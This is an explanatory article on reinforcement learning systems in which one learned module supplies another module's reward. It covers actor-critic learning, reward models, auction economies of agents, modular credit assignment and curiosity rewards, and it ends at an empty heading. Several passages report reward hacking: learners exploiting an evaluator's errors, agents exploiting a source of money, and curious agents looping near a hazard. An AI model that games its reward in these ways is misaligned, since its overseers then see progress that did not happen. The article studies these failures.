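# Learned signals as rewards between the modules of a reinforcement learning system

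## What does it mean for one module to supply another module's reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a number, called the reward, that scores what it has done. In the textbook case, a person writes the rule that produces the reward, such as one point for a win at backgammon and nothing for a loss. In many systems, though, the reward comes from another part of the same system, and that part has itself learned from data. It may be a network that predicts what the program will see next, a network that compares a camera image with a sentence, or a language model that grades another language model's answers.

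A module is a part of a learning system with its own outputs and its own training signal. The evaluator is the module whose learned output becomes a reward, and the learner is the module that trains on this reward.

### The basic terms

Sutton and Barto give the standard account in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their 2018 textbook. An agent and an environment interact in steps. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state s, and picks an action a. The environment then returns a reward r, always a single number, and a new state s′. In one example, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the charge in its battery, high or low, and its actions are to search, to wait for someone to bring a can, or to go and recharge. The reward is +1 for each can it collects and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

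The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, which gives each action a probability in each state. Picking whatever pays best right now makes a poor policy, because a search on a low battery may bring in a can at once and a rescue soon after. So the agent maximises the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which a discount γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

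In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent 15 steps away and 0.84 to an agent 17 steps away. Discounting therefore gives the agent a small but steady incentive to finish sooner.

The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps to its current policy, whereas reward measures only the step just taken. In a small grid world from Sutton and Barto's chapter, every move out of one special cell earns a reward of 10, but the cell's value under a random policy is only 8.8 because the move puts the agent near the edge of the grid, where it tends to incur penalties.

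### An evaluator and a learner

Sutton and Barto always treat the computation of reward as external to the agent. They argue that it defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Reward can still be computed inside the same machine, because they draw the agent's boundary where its control ends, which puts even a robot's own motors and sensors in the environment. They add that a complicated robot may contain many agents, each with its own boundary, so one module can belong to another module's environment. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004) built on this idea by splitting the environment into external and internal parts and placing the source of reward in the internal part, inside the same "organism" as the agent.

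In symbols, let φ stand for the evaluator's adjustable parameters and θ for the learner's. The evaluator encodes a state as a list of numbers f_φ(s), its representation of that state. A readout g, often a simple formula, turns such codes into a reward:

r_φ(s, a, s′) = g(f_φ(s), a, f_φ(s′))

The learner then adjusts θ so that its policy maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards:

J(θ) = E[r_φ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r_φ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r_φ(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …]

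In this formula θ matters only through the actions it leads to, and φ counts as given.

Murphy describes a common way to compute a reward when the goal is stated in words. One network encodes the current image, another encodes the sentence that states the goal, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two codes. If the sentence has the code (4, 3) and the image has the code (3, 4), the reward is 24/25, or 0.96. If the image has the code (3, −4) instead, the reward is 0. The same calculation applies to real codes, which have hundreds of components.

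*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest formal match to the whole set-up. In one of its tasks, the learner moves a small window over a cluttered picture containing a handwritten digit, and a classifier identifies the digit using only those glimpses. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct digit, minus the logarithm of that digit's prior probability. With ten equally likely digits, a classifier that assigns 0.5 to the correct one produces a reward of ln 0.5 − ln 0.1, about 1.6, while one that assigns 0.05 produces about −0.7. People supply the correct labels, but the learner learns which parts of a picture to look at from the classifier's confidence.

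Such a reward is intrinsic, meaning that the system computes it internally instead of receiving it from the environment. It is usually also a proxy for the task reward, which expresses what the whole system is meant to achieve but may be rare, take a lot of computation, or be impossible to compute.

### What sets it apart from similar designs

Singh and colleagues describe the usual practice as formulating one problem and tailoring a reward function to it by hand. A hand-written rule stays the same throughout training and anyone can read it, though it can be just as wrong as a learned one. A learned reward depends on the evaluator's data, so its builders may not know beforehand which states will score high.

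An auxiliary loss trains a network without rewarding it, though the two can look similar on paper. A loss is a number that training pushes down, and designers add an auxiliary one to help a network learn a better representation. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, trained an agent to find a hidden reward in an 8×8 grid. An encoder compressed a picture of the grid into a short code, ten numbers long in one experiment. One network used the code to estimate how good each action was, and another used it to predict the next code. All three trained together, so the prediction errors also changed the encoder, and the agent reached its best performance in fewer training steps than it did without the predictor. The reward still came from outside the agent, not from the predictor.

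The two designs differ in how the system uses the prediction error. In Fang and Stachenfeld's agent, the encoder and predictor change to make the error small. If the action-choosing part had received the same error as a reward, it would have changed to make the error large, and the agent would have sought out surprises, which is the principle of curiosity-driven exploration.

Modules can also pass each other gradients, and a gradient carries more information than a reward. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains that a network in supervised learning receives an error vector, which contains a direction of correction for each output, while evaluative feedback is a score with no direction. Suppose a learner sends 3 volts to a motor and receives a reward of 0.4. The reward doesn't indicate whether more voltage would have been better, so the learner has to try 3.5 and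 compare. The derivative of the score with respect to the voltage would have shown whether to raise or lower it without another trial. Learning from a reward therefore requires a good deal of exploration, but it works where no chain of derivatives exists, for example when a physical world or a game sits between the action and the score.

Designers sometimes block gradients between modules on purpose. In *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) trained one module to learn how an environment changes and a second to act using the representation from the first module's encoder. They placed a stop-gradient operator between the two, which prevents the second module's errors from altering the encoder. The encoder supplies the second module with only a representation, and the second module learns from the environment's reward.

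### Four degrees of coupling

Evaluator-learner systems differ in whether φ can change during training and, if so, in whether the learner's behaviour can influence the change.

A **frozen evaluator** keeps its parameters φ fixed while the learner trains. This is a standard design for language models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the reward model as a function, typically learned from human preference data, that maps a prompt and a response to a single number. During the policy's training, the reward model only scores responses, making one pass over each finished response and computing no gradients. The same response to the same prompt therefore gets the same score throughout training. Freezing does not correct the evaluator's mistakes, and the learner has the entire run to find them.

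**Evaluator trained on separate data.** Here φ comes from data that the learner did not help produce. Murphy's example is MineCLIP, a reward model for the video game Minecraft. It takes the last few frames of play and a goal in plain language, such as shearing a sheep to obtain wool, and scores how well they match. It was trained on a large collection of videos paired with text, using contrastive learning, which pulls the codes of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Retraining it on more such videos halfway through a run would change the rewards, but the learner could not have influenced that change. In practice, developers usually finish this training before the run and then freeze the model, so this category overlaps with the frozen one.

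**Evaluator trained on the learner's data.** Here the learner's behaviour feeds back into φ, so the evaluator and learner train together. In *EvoRS* (2026), a language-model policy generates groups of responses and the reward system scores them. Once every N policy updates, a separate designer agent studies the responses and scores and proposes revisions to the reward system. The reward system stays fixed between revisions, so the learner's reward function changes abruptly. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) makes more frequent updates, adjusting both the reward model and the policy after each new batch of data on which of two responses was chosen.

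**Evaluator that shares the learner's parameters.** If φ and θ overlap, an update meant to improve the policy also changes the reward. Suppose a task has only one available action, and the evaluator's reward for that action equals θ, the learner's parameter. The task reward cannot rise because the policy has no other action to choose. A method that follows the gradient of the evaluator's reward will still increase θ indefinitely, and the training curve will misleadingly show steady improvement.

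Real systems often mix these degrees. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), an 8.2-billion-parameter model both answers prompts and writes the rubrics, or grading criteria, for the answers. A smaller frozen model does the scoring, so the learner's updates can change the criteria but not the model that applies them. *DCRL* (2026) is a borderline case because its reward model starts with the same weights as the policy but is then updated separately, so the two networks differ after the first update.

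Sutton and Barto require that the agent be unable to change how its reward is computed. This condition holds fully if the evaluator is frozen, less well if the learner supplies the evaluator's data, and perhaps not at all if the two share parameters.

### The simplest case: actor and critic

Actor-critic learning is the oldest well-understood example, and small enough to work by hand. Barto, Sutton and Anderson used it in 1983 to balance a pole on a moving cart. The actor is the learner: it chooses actions. The critic is the evaluator: it predicts the value V(s) of each state. After every step the system computes the temporal-difference error,

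δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's prediction before the action. The rest, r + γV(s′), is an updated estimate based on the reward received and the prediction for the new state. A positive δ means the outcome was better than predicted, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. A negative δ makes the action less likely, and a δ of zero changes nothing.

Suppose an action earns no immediate reward (r = 0), and let γ = 0.9, V(s) = 0.5 and V(s′) = 0.8. Then δ = 0.72 − 0.5 = +0.22, and the actor becomes more likely to take the action. Now suppose the critic wrongly estimates V(s′) as 0.4. Then δ = 0.36 − 0.5 = −0.14. The action and its effect on the world are the same, but the actor becomes less likely to take it, solely because of an error in another module.

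In this design the error does not last, because the critic trains on the same δ as the actor, and δ contains the real reward, r. Suppose the next action from s′ ends the episode and gives a reward of 0.8. The critic's error is then 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4. If the critic corrects half of each error, V(s′) rises to 0.6 after one visit and 0.7 after two. With V(s) held at 0.5 for simplicity, the δ for the original action goes from −0.14 to +0.04 and then to +0.13, so the actor gets the right signal again.

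Barto explains that a prediction can improve by moving towards another prediction from the same faulty critic because the target also includes the reward r, which is newly observed. He calls this "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". Under fairly general conditions the predictions converge on the correct values, at least while the policy stays fixed. Barto also traces how this helps when reward arrives only at the end, as when an animal must make a series of movements before it tastes food. The first success strengthens only the last movement. The critic then begins to predict food one step earlier, and that prediction rewards the movement before. Over many trials the signal moves back to the start of the sequence. The actor can learn from immediate feedback alone because that feedback already includes the critic's predictions of future reward.

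All of this depends on a part of the critic that does not learn. Barto divides the critic into an adaptive part, which makes the predictions, and a fixed part, which delivers the primary reward and keeps correcting the adaptive part. Many later designs have no equivalent of this fixed part. When a frozen reward model overrates a certain style of answer, no later reward lowers the score. The error stays and the learner trains on it, unless the designers add a check that neither module produces, such as a test result or a human label.

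Three difficulties recur in systems of this kind. First, the reward changes as φ changes, so the same action in the same state earns different amounts at different times. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that an agent generally cannot find one fixed policy that is optimal under such a non-stationary reward. Second, the modules form a feedback loop in which an immature evaluator gives noisy rewards that hold the learner back, and an immature learner, as Li and colleagues observed, collects too little useful data to improve the evaluator. Third, a learner can raise r_φ without achieving what r_φ was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. For example, a chess program rewarded for captures might keep taking pieces and lose the game.

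## How do modules pass credit, and how do their aims come apart?

An actor-critic system has one part that acts and one that evaluates. A system with many acting parts must also determine how much each contributed to the reward, which is called the credit assignment problem. If a part can get credit without helping, training strengthens it anyway, and its aim no longer matches that of the whole system. Computer scientists ran into this early, in programs built from many small rules.

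### The bucket brigade and its parasites

In the 1970s, John Holland began work on classifier systems, which are collections of if-then rules that communicate through a shared message board. When the messages on the board satisfy a rule's condition, the rule can post a message, which may trigger another rule or act on the world.

Under the bucket-brigade algorithm of Holland (1985), eligible rules must also bid for the right to post, and only the highest bidders become active. A rule's bid depends on its strength, a running balance of what it has received and given up, and on its specificity, how much information its condition requires. *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems* gives the bid as the product of these two numbers and a constant well below one. The winning bids go into a "bucket", which the rules that won on the previous step share equally. Reward from the environment goes to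 the rule that produced the last output.

In an example chain, rule A triggers rule B, and B triggers rule C, whose action receives a reward of 50 from the environment. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. C passes its bid to B, B passes its bid to A, and A's bid leaves the system because no rule came before it.

| Strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
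| After run 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After run 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After run 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| Long run | 500 | 500 | 500 |

On the first run only C gains, since it pays 10 and earns 50. Its higher strength raises its bid to 14, so B gains 4 on the second run, and A gains a little on the third. In the long run every rule pays 50 and receives 50. Payments between neighbours alone have moved credit back along the chain, much as credit moves between states in actor-critic learning.

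A parasite, rule P, can respond to the same message as A and post something that also satisfies B's condition, but do no useful work. B's payment of 50 then splits between A and P. On the first run P bids 10 and collects 25, while A bids 50 and collects 25. Eventually both settle at a strength of 250, so the payments no longer distinguish the useful rule from the parasite. With four parasites, A's share would be only 10, and a worse rule could easily outbid it.

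Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, recounts this history in the essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*. Parasites proved hard to get rid of. Rules could in principle choose which other rules to credit, but that choice is a complex task, and each rule is meant to be a tiny fragment of a thought process. Some researchers stopped passing credit between rules and instead evolved whole sets of rules, scoring each set on its overall performance. A useless rule then takes no credit from its neighbours, but this approach gives up Holland's goal of assigning credit while the system runs.

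### Property rights in the Hayek machine

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blame unclear ownership for the failure of Holland's scheme. Many rules are active at once and share the reward, so a rule can earn reward just by being active when it arrives, even if the rule's action does harm.

Their alternative, the Hayek machine, sells the whole world to one agent at a time, where each agent is a small program with a sum of money. In each auction, every agent simulates its program on the current state to produce a number that serves as its estimate of the resulting state's value. It bids that number or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, carries out its actions, keeps any reward from the world and then receives the next winner's bid. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves and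 take a share of the copies' profits, while agents that fall below their starting capital disappear.

Three conditions are meant to keep private gain in line with the common good: everything has an owner, every transaction is voluntary, and one agent's payment is always another's income. Under these conditions, the parasite P from the earlier example goes broke. Suppose B would pay 50 for the world once A has done its work. P can buy the world from A only by outbidding B, so it pays 51, does nothing, and sells to B for 50, losing 1 each time.

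The prices also come to act as a value function. Baum's earlier paper on the same machine, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, describes the market price as a learned estimate of the future reward from using a given agent. In Baum and Durdanovic's runs, the system began to solve problems effectively at about the time the first and last bids of a run diverged, which means the agents had started to price states differently.

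The main test was a puzzle called Blocks World. The program had to copy a tower of coloured blocks, moving one block at a time among three other stacks, and it earned a reward only for a finished copy. The version in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) could solve such puzzles at any size, but only with extra rewards for partial progress. Baum and Durdanovic's system solved almost all random puzzles with towers 200 blocks high without those extra rewards, while competing methods reached only eight. Their system also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

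They then tested the system with their own rules broken. When they picked the winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids, the system never got past six blocks. When they let money appear from nowhere, the agents evolved to exploit the source of money instead of solving puzzles. When money leaked out too fast, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents. These runs are good evidence that the conditions matter and that the auction alone isn't enough.

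The remedy is limited because ownership is clear only because one agent acts at a time, and every agent must be able to simulate its program before it bids. These conditions suit puzzles better than a robot whose parts all move together. They also suit language models, which can easily take turns. *Economy of Minds* (2026) generalises the Hayek machine to a population of agents that share one frozen language model but have different prompts, bids and wealth. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that the researchers tried it in areas including mathematics, finance, scientific research and hardware design.

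### A reward for handing over the task

A robot controller may need several modules to be partly in charge at once. Samejima, Doya and Kawato (2003), in *Inter-module credit assignment in modular reinforcement learning*, worked out how to pass credit in that case. Each of their modules contains a predictor of what will happen next and a controller with its own value function, Vᵢ. The module also has a responsibility λᵢ between 0 and 1, which is high when its predictor is doing better than the others. The responsibilities add up to 1, and the value of a state for the whole system is the weighted sum of the modules' values:

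V(s) = λ₁V₁(s) + λ₂V₂(s) + …

The obvious way to train such a system is to compute one temporal-difference error for the whole and divide it in proportion to responsibility. But many combinations of V₁, V₂ and so on give the same total, so the total can be right while an individual module has learned nothing useful. Samejima and colleagues instead gave each module an error of its own,

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s),

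and required that the weighted sum of these errors equal the error of the whole system. That leads to a "modular reward" with two parts, the real reward r and an "imaginary" reward for passing the task on:

rᵢ = r + wᵢ · γ · Σⱼ (λⱼ′ − λⱼ) Vⱼ(s′)

Here λⱼ and λⱼ′ are module j's responsibilities before and after the step, and the sum runs over all modules. If module i's responsibility is falling, its weight wᵢ is λᵢ divided by the sum of the squared responsibilities of all modules whose responsibility is falling. Otherwise, wᵢ is zero.

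Suppose module 1 hands full control to module 2, with γ = 0.9 and no real reward. In the new state, V₁ is 2 and V₂ is 8. The sum is (0 − 1) × 2 + (1 − 0) × 8 = 6, so module 1 receives 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Its error is then 5.4 + 0.9 × 2 − V₁(s), or 7.2 − V₁(s), where 7.2 is the discounted value that module 2 assigns to the new state. Module 1 therefore learns to bring about states that module 2 values highly. If V₂ were only 1, module 1 would receive a penalty of 0.9 for the handover. If V₂ were wrong, module 1 would learn from the wrong value until real rewards corrected module 2.

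In one experiment, an agent chased four kinds of moving target on a 7×7 grid. The targets always appeared in the same order, the agent could not see which kind it was chasing, and only the fourth catch earned a reward. The modular reward produced a near-optimal policy faster than the divided error did. In the other experiment, a weak motor had to swing a pendulum upright, with a reward only near the top. One module controlled the bottom of the swing and another the top. With the divided error, the system rarely succeeded within 200 trials because the reward at the top had little influence on the module at the bottom. Sharing the imaginary reward among all modules helped, and giving it to the module that was handing over control worked best.

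Both tests were small, and the modules took over in a fixed order. In the pendulum task, the researchers also derived the two predictors from the equations of motion, so the system did not have to discover how to divide the problem.

Choosing modules by how well they predict the world fails when the goal changes and the world does not. Sugimoto, Haruno and colleagues (2012), in *MOSAIC for Multiple-Reward Environments*, give the example of a robot that plays both tennis and squash. Their design, MOSAIC-MR, has one set of modules to predict rewards, another to predict motion and a third to control. A controller takes charge when its own temporal-difference error is small, that is, when its value estimates fit the present situation. In their test a pendulum had to lean left or right, with or without wind, and the combinations alternated. The cumulative rewards at the end of training were:

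| Condition | MOSAIC-MR | Modules chosen by motion prediction | Single controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, no wind | 7.4 | −2.8 | 2.7 |
| Right, no wind | 7.3 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Left, wind | 5.7 | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Right, wind | 6.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The middle column shows the older design, which lacks the modular reward that Samejima and colleagues added to it. It could detect the wind but not the goal, so it learned to lean right and failed at leaning left. In MOSAIC-MR, each of the four controllers came to handle one condition. However, Sugimoto and colleagues had trained the reward and motion predictors beforehand, and their error formula has no term for another module's value. The design selects the right controller for the current reward, but it does not give a controller credit for setting up the next one.

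### Does learning to act require a predictor?

In the Hayek machine and in modular reward, value estimates carry credit from one module to another. Demski argues that something of the kind is unavoidable. The argument has four steps:

1. To learn, a system needs an update, a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement.
2. Prediction gets its updates for free. If a forecast gave rain a 30% chance and it rained, the observation itself shows that the forecast should have been higher.
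3. Action does not. A reward of 5 doesn't show which earlier action caused it or what a different action would have earned, so it isn't clear whether 5 is good or bad.
4. The updates for action must therefore come from something that already has them. One part learns to predict value, and its predictions show the acting part how to change.

Demski calls the missing signal in step 3 the "gradient gap" and presents the argument as conjecture. Demski also dislikes the conclusion, because a single learning process would be more elegant than two, with the predictive part protected so that the acting part can't corrupt it. Evolution seems to manage without a predictor, since reproductive success directly selects among genomes. But an engineer who imitates evolution still needs a signal to decide which programs survive.

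In the comments, one reader objected that the algorithm REINFORCE learns to act without a critic. REINFORCE plays through an episode, such as one game of chess, adds up the reward, and adjusts the probability of each action it took, in proportion to the reward that followed. Bad moves in a winning game also become more probable, but these errors cancel out over many games, so on this view a critic only makes learning faster.

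Demski replied that the episode serves as the critic. Dividing experience into separate games assumes that nothing in one game affects the reward in the next. This is a simple, hard-wired model of which actions cause which rewards, and an animal or robot that lives one continuous life has no episode boundaries. The reader then proposed a version without episodes, in which each reward strengthens all earlier actions, but strengthens older ones less. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 would count as 9 for the last action and 8.1 for the one before.

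Demski first treated the shrinking weights on distant rewards as another crude model, but later accepted that they can express how much those rewards matter to the system. Mistaken credit should still average out, so REINFORCE became "a plausible counterexample" to the strong claim that learning to act is impossible without a learned predictor. That claim therefore looks wrong, although Demski still worries that averaging works only if similar situations keep coming back. A weaker claim still holds, which is that without a predictor the learning signal is much noisier and the system needs many more comparable experiences.

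### Changing one module without disturbing the others

Doing without a predictor also causes a problem when only part of a system needs to change. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, imagine a burrito restaurant where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burritos. If the meat makes customers ill, the bad reviews should change only what the second cook does.

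Their condition concerns the corrections δ₁, …, δ_T that a learning algorithm sends to the decisions in a sequence. Let x be the record of what happened and f the current decision functions. The condition is

I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0,

where I measures shared information. Once x and f are known, in other words, one correction must reveal nothing further about another. Nobody can compute this quantity in general, so Chang and colleagues turn it into a check on the algorithm's structure: no hidden intermediate result may feed into more than one correction. The decision functions must also start out independent, which rules out shared parameters.

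Policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, all fail to correct each action independently, because they adjust probabilities that must add up to 1. If three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and training cuts the first to 0.2, the other two must rise, for instance to 0.48 and 0.32, though the system has learned nothing about them. Methods that add up rewards over several steps also fail, because the same sum enters several corrections. One-step temporal-difference methods do keep corrections independent, as long as no two states in the sequence lead to the same next state. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, does so when it stores those estimates in a table, but the usual neural-network version does not, because its actions share weights.

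Chang and colleagues tested a method that passes, the cloned Vickrey society. As in the Hayek machine, a separate bidder represents each action and the highest bidder acts, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. They compared it with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on tasks of two or three decisions. After training, they altered each task so that one decision had to change. Both methods had learned the original tasks about equally fast, but the auction adapted faster in all nine cases, and 13.9 times faster when the change affected the last of three decisions. PPO tended to unlearn the good early decisions and then had to relearn them.

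A version of PPO with a separate network for each action fell in between, so separate networks alone do not explain the difference. They may explain the result of another experiment, in which Chang and colleagues trained the systems on a second task and then returned to the first. The auction relearned the first task more than ten times faster than ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did just as well. The tasks were tiny, and the theory guarantees independence only within a single update. It is not known how much of the advantage would remain in a large system.

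### Combining modules with different aims

So far the modules have worked towards one task reward. An animal has to find food and water, stay warm and avoid danger, and these needs often conflict. A designer can add these needs up into one reward, or train a separate module for each need and combine the modules' recommendations.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared a single-network agent with a modular one. Each simulated agent lived on a grid with four resources in different places. It had to keep four internal levels, such as blood sugar, near 5 as they steadily fell. The single-network agent received one reward for reducing its total deviation from the targets. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each with a reward for one level. Each network estimated the value of every move,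 and the agent added up the four estimates and usually took the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters.

The single network needed a long, well-chosen period of random moves at the start, while the modular agent did at least as well with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suspect that each module's choices add to the others' exploration, because when the thirst module wins the vote, the food module receives data from a part of the grid it would not have selected.

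Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, far outside anything the agent had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three under control, while the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover. This is partly because the summed reward is the drop in the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. When the other levels are on target, reducing one deviation from 1 to 0 earns a reward of 1, but when another level is stuck 15 away from its target, the same improvement earns about 0.002. Separate rewards prevent one level from obscuring progress on the others, though a different way of summing might also have reduced the problem.

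One weakness of voting is that a module trained by Q-learning values each action as if it will get its own best choice afterwards, even though the other modules may outvote it. In *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, Rothkopf and Ballard (2010) therefore prefer a rule called SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, whichever module voted for it.

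They also cover the case where the modules receive only one overall reward and must estimate their own shares. Each module subtracts the other active modules' estimated rewards from the total and takes the remainder as its share. This works because different modules are active at different times. If modules A and B together earn 5, A and C earn 7, and B and C earn 8, then the shares must be 2, 3 and 5. If A and B were always active together, no amount of data would be enough to determine their individual shares. Varied combinations of tasks therefore make learning easier. The method worked in a foraging problem and for a simulated person pursuing several goals at once.

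Difference rewards reward each participant for its marginal contribution, which is the group's result minus the result the group would have had without that participant. If a team scores 10, and would score 4 without module A, then A receives 6. A parasite would receive nothing. A reader proposed a similar scheme to Demski, who pointed out that a system learning as it goes cannot rerun the past with one part missing. It needs a model of what would have happened, so it again needs the predictive evaluator. Another comment noted that removal can be a misleading test, since a person would die without blood but does not benefit from having more of it.

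Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, use an approximation that each robot can compute alone. Their simulated robots collect pucks and lose time whenever they have to avoid each other. A selfish reward would be the robot's productive time P minus its time C spent on avoidance. The difference reward also charges for the time that the other robots lose:

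Δ = βP − αC − (n − 1)(α + β)C̄

Here α is the rate at which a robot loses productivity in collisions, β is the rate at which it gains productivity while foraging, n is the number of robots, and C̄ is an estimate of the others' lost time. With α = β = 1, three robots, 20 seconds of productive time and 5 seconds lost by each robot, the selfish reward is 15 but the difference reward is −5, so a manoeuvre that benefits one robot can be a net loss for the group.

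Inside each robot, eight small learners, one for each sensor, recommend a direction, and a fixed procedure called the council combines their recommendations. All eight learners receive the same reward, whatever each recommended; difference rewards are not used at this level. This design saves memory. The eight learners need 16 states in total, while one learner that sees all the sensors needs 256. If each sensor also reported which way a neighbour was heading, the eight learners would need 72 states and the single learner about 43 million.

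In an arena with a central base, the modular robots matched a standard hand-written avoidance procedure, but learners with the full 256 states did better when the arena held 28 or more robots. With two bases, the modular robots did worse than the hand-written procedure.

When Shtossel and Kaminka replaced the difference reward with the selfish one, the full-state learners did much worse and the modular robots hardly changed. They call this robustness and have no explanation for it. The reward may have had little influence on the modular robots even before the change. A learner whose sensor detects no neighbour always recommends its own direction. Much of the council's behaviour is therefore built in, and changing the reward cannot affect it.

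## What happens when one module's prediction error is the reward?

Most of the modules described so far divide up a reward that the environment supplies, but some environments supply almost none. If the only reward in a maze is hundreds of steps from the start, a learner that moves at random may never find it and so have nothing to learn from. A curiosity reward gives the learner another signal. One module predicts what will happen next, and the learner earns a reward wherever the prediction is wrong.

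In state s the learner takes action a, and the predictive model forecasts the next state, ŝ′. The environment then moves to the true next state, s′, and the system adds the forecast's error to any task reward:

r = r_task + β‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

The double bars and the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers, and β sets how much curiosity counts. Finally, the model trains on the actual outcome, so its next forecast in the same situation should be closer. Suppose β is 1 and the model forecasts that a ball will land at (2, 3), but it lands at (2, 5). The curiosity reward is 4. If the model forecasts (2, 4.5) for the next identical throw, the reward is only 0.25, and the learner has more to gain from trying something else.

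The predictive model is an evaluator that trains on the learner's data, and its training removes the errors that the learner seeks out.

### Error in learned features

Predicting every pixel of the next image is hard and mostly pointless. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict the position of each leaf, so the error stays high and keeps rewarding the agent for watching, although the leaves have no effect on it. The paper's Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) measures the error in features instead of pixels.

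An encoder turns each state s into a list of features, z. An inverse model receives the features before and after a step, z and z′, and guesses which action the agent took in between. Its mistakes train the encoder, so the features only need to contain what helps to identify the agent's own action. A forward model then predicts the next features, ẑ′, from z and the action. Its error, multiplied by a scaling factor η, is the reward:

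r = (η/2)‖ẑ′ − z′‖²

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, where the only task reward was +1 for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps from the vest, an ordinary actor-critic learner never found it, while the same learner with ICM reached a perfect score. Starting 350 steps away, ICM succeeded in about two thirds of the runs, and a version that predicted pixels never succeeded. Replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers didn't work at all, so the gain did not come merely from adding noise to the reward.

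In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent whose only reward was curiosity got through about 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because dying cut it off from new parts of the game. It did not get past a pit that takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. An agent that falls in doesn't see what lies beyond the pit, so it gets no sign that there is more to explore.

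In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the task reward from 54 environments, most of them Atari games. They also hid the end of each game from the agent, because in some games an agent can score highly if it is rewarded only for surviving. Agents with ICM's features still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, each broken brick leaves a less familiar pattern, so a curious agent keeps hitting bricks, which also earns points.

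These scores partly reflect how games are designed. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers lay out games to lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and progress tend to coincide. In games where they don't, a curious agent can do worse than one that acts at random.

The study also tested features from an untrained network with random weights. They did nearly as well as the learned features, beating random play in 70% of the games, perhaps because fixed features give the forward model a stable target. The learned features transferred better to a new *Mario* level with a different colour scheme.

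### Error in matching a random network

If random features are good enough to predict with, a random network can also set the whole prediction problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave one network, the target T, random weights that never change. A second network, the predictor P, trains to reproduce the target's output for the states the agent visits. The reward is the remaining mismatch:

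r = ‖P(s′) − T(s′)‖²

This design, RND for short, measures how unfamiliar a state is without forecasting the future. The target's output means nothing in itself, but the predictor matches it only on the kinds of input it was trained on, so its error is higher in unfamiliar states. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose. In principle, a strong enough training method could make the predictor match the target on every input, which would eliminate the reward, but ordinary training did not generalise that far.

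The main test used Atari games with very rare rewards. The table compares average scores for RND, a reward based on predicting the next state, and the same algorithm with no curiosity reward.

| Game | RND | Next-state error | No curiosity | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
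| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of locked rooms and traps, the best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms but rarely finished the level. Finishing requires saving two keys for the last two doors, but using them earlier brings an immediate reward, and the curiosity reward for saving them was too small. The agents also developed an unwanted habit of jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates once they had collected every task reward they could get reliably. Burda and colleagues suspect that the agents had rarely survived in such dangerous places, so the places remained unfamiliar and kept producing a curiosity reward.

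### The noisy television

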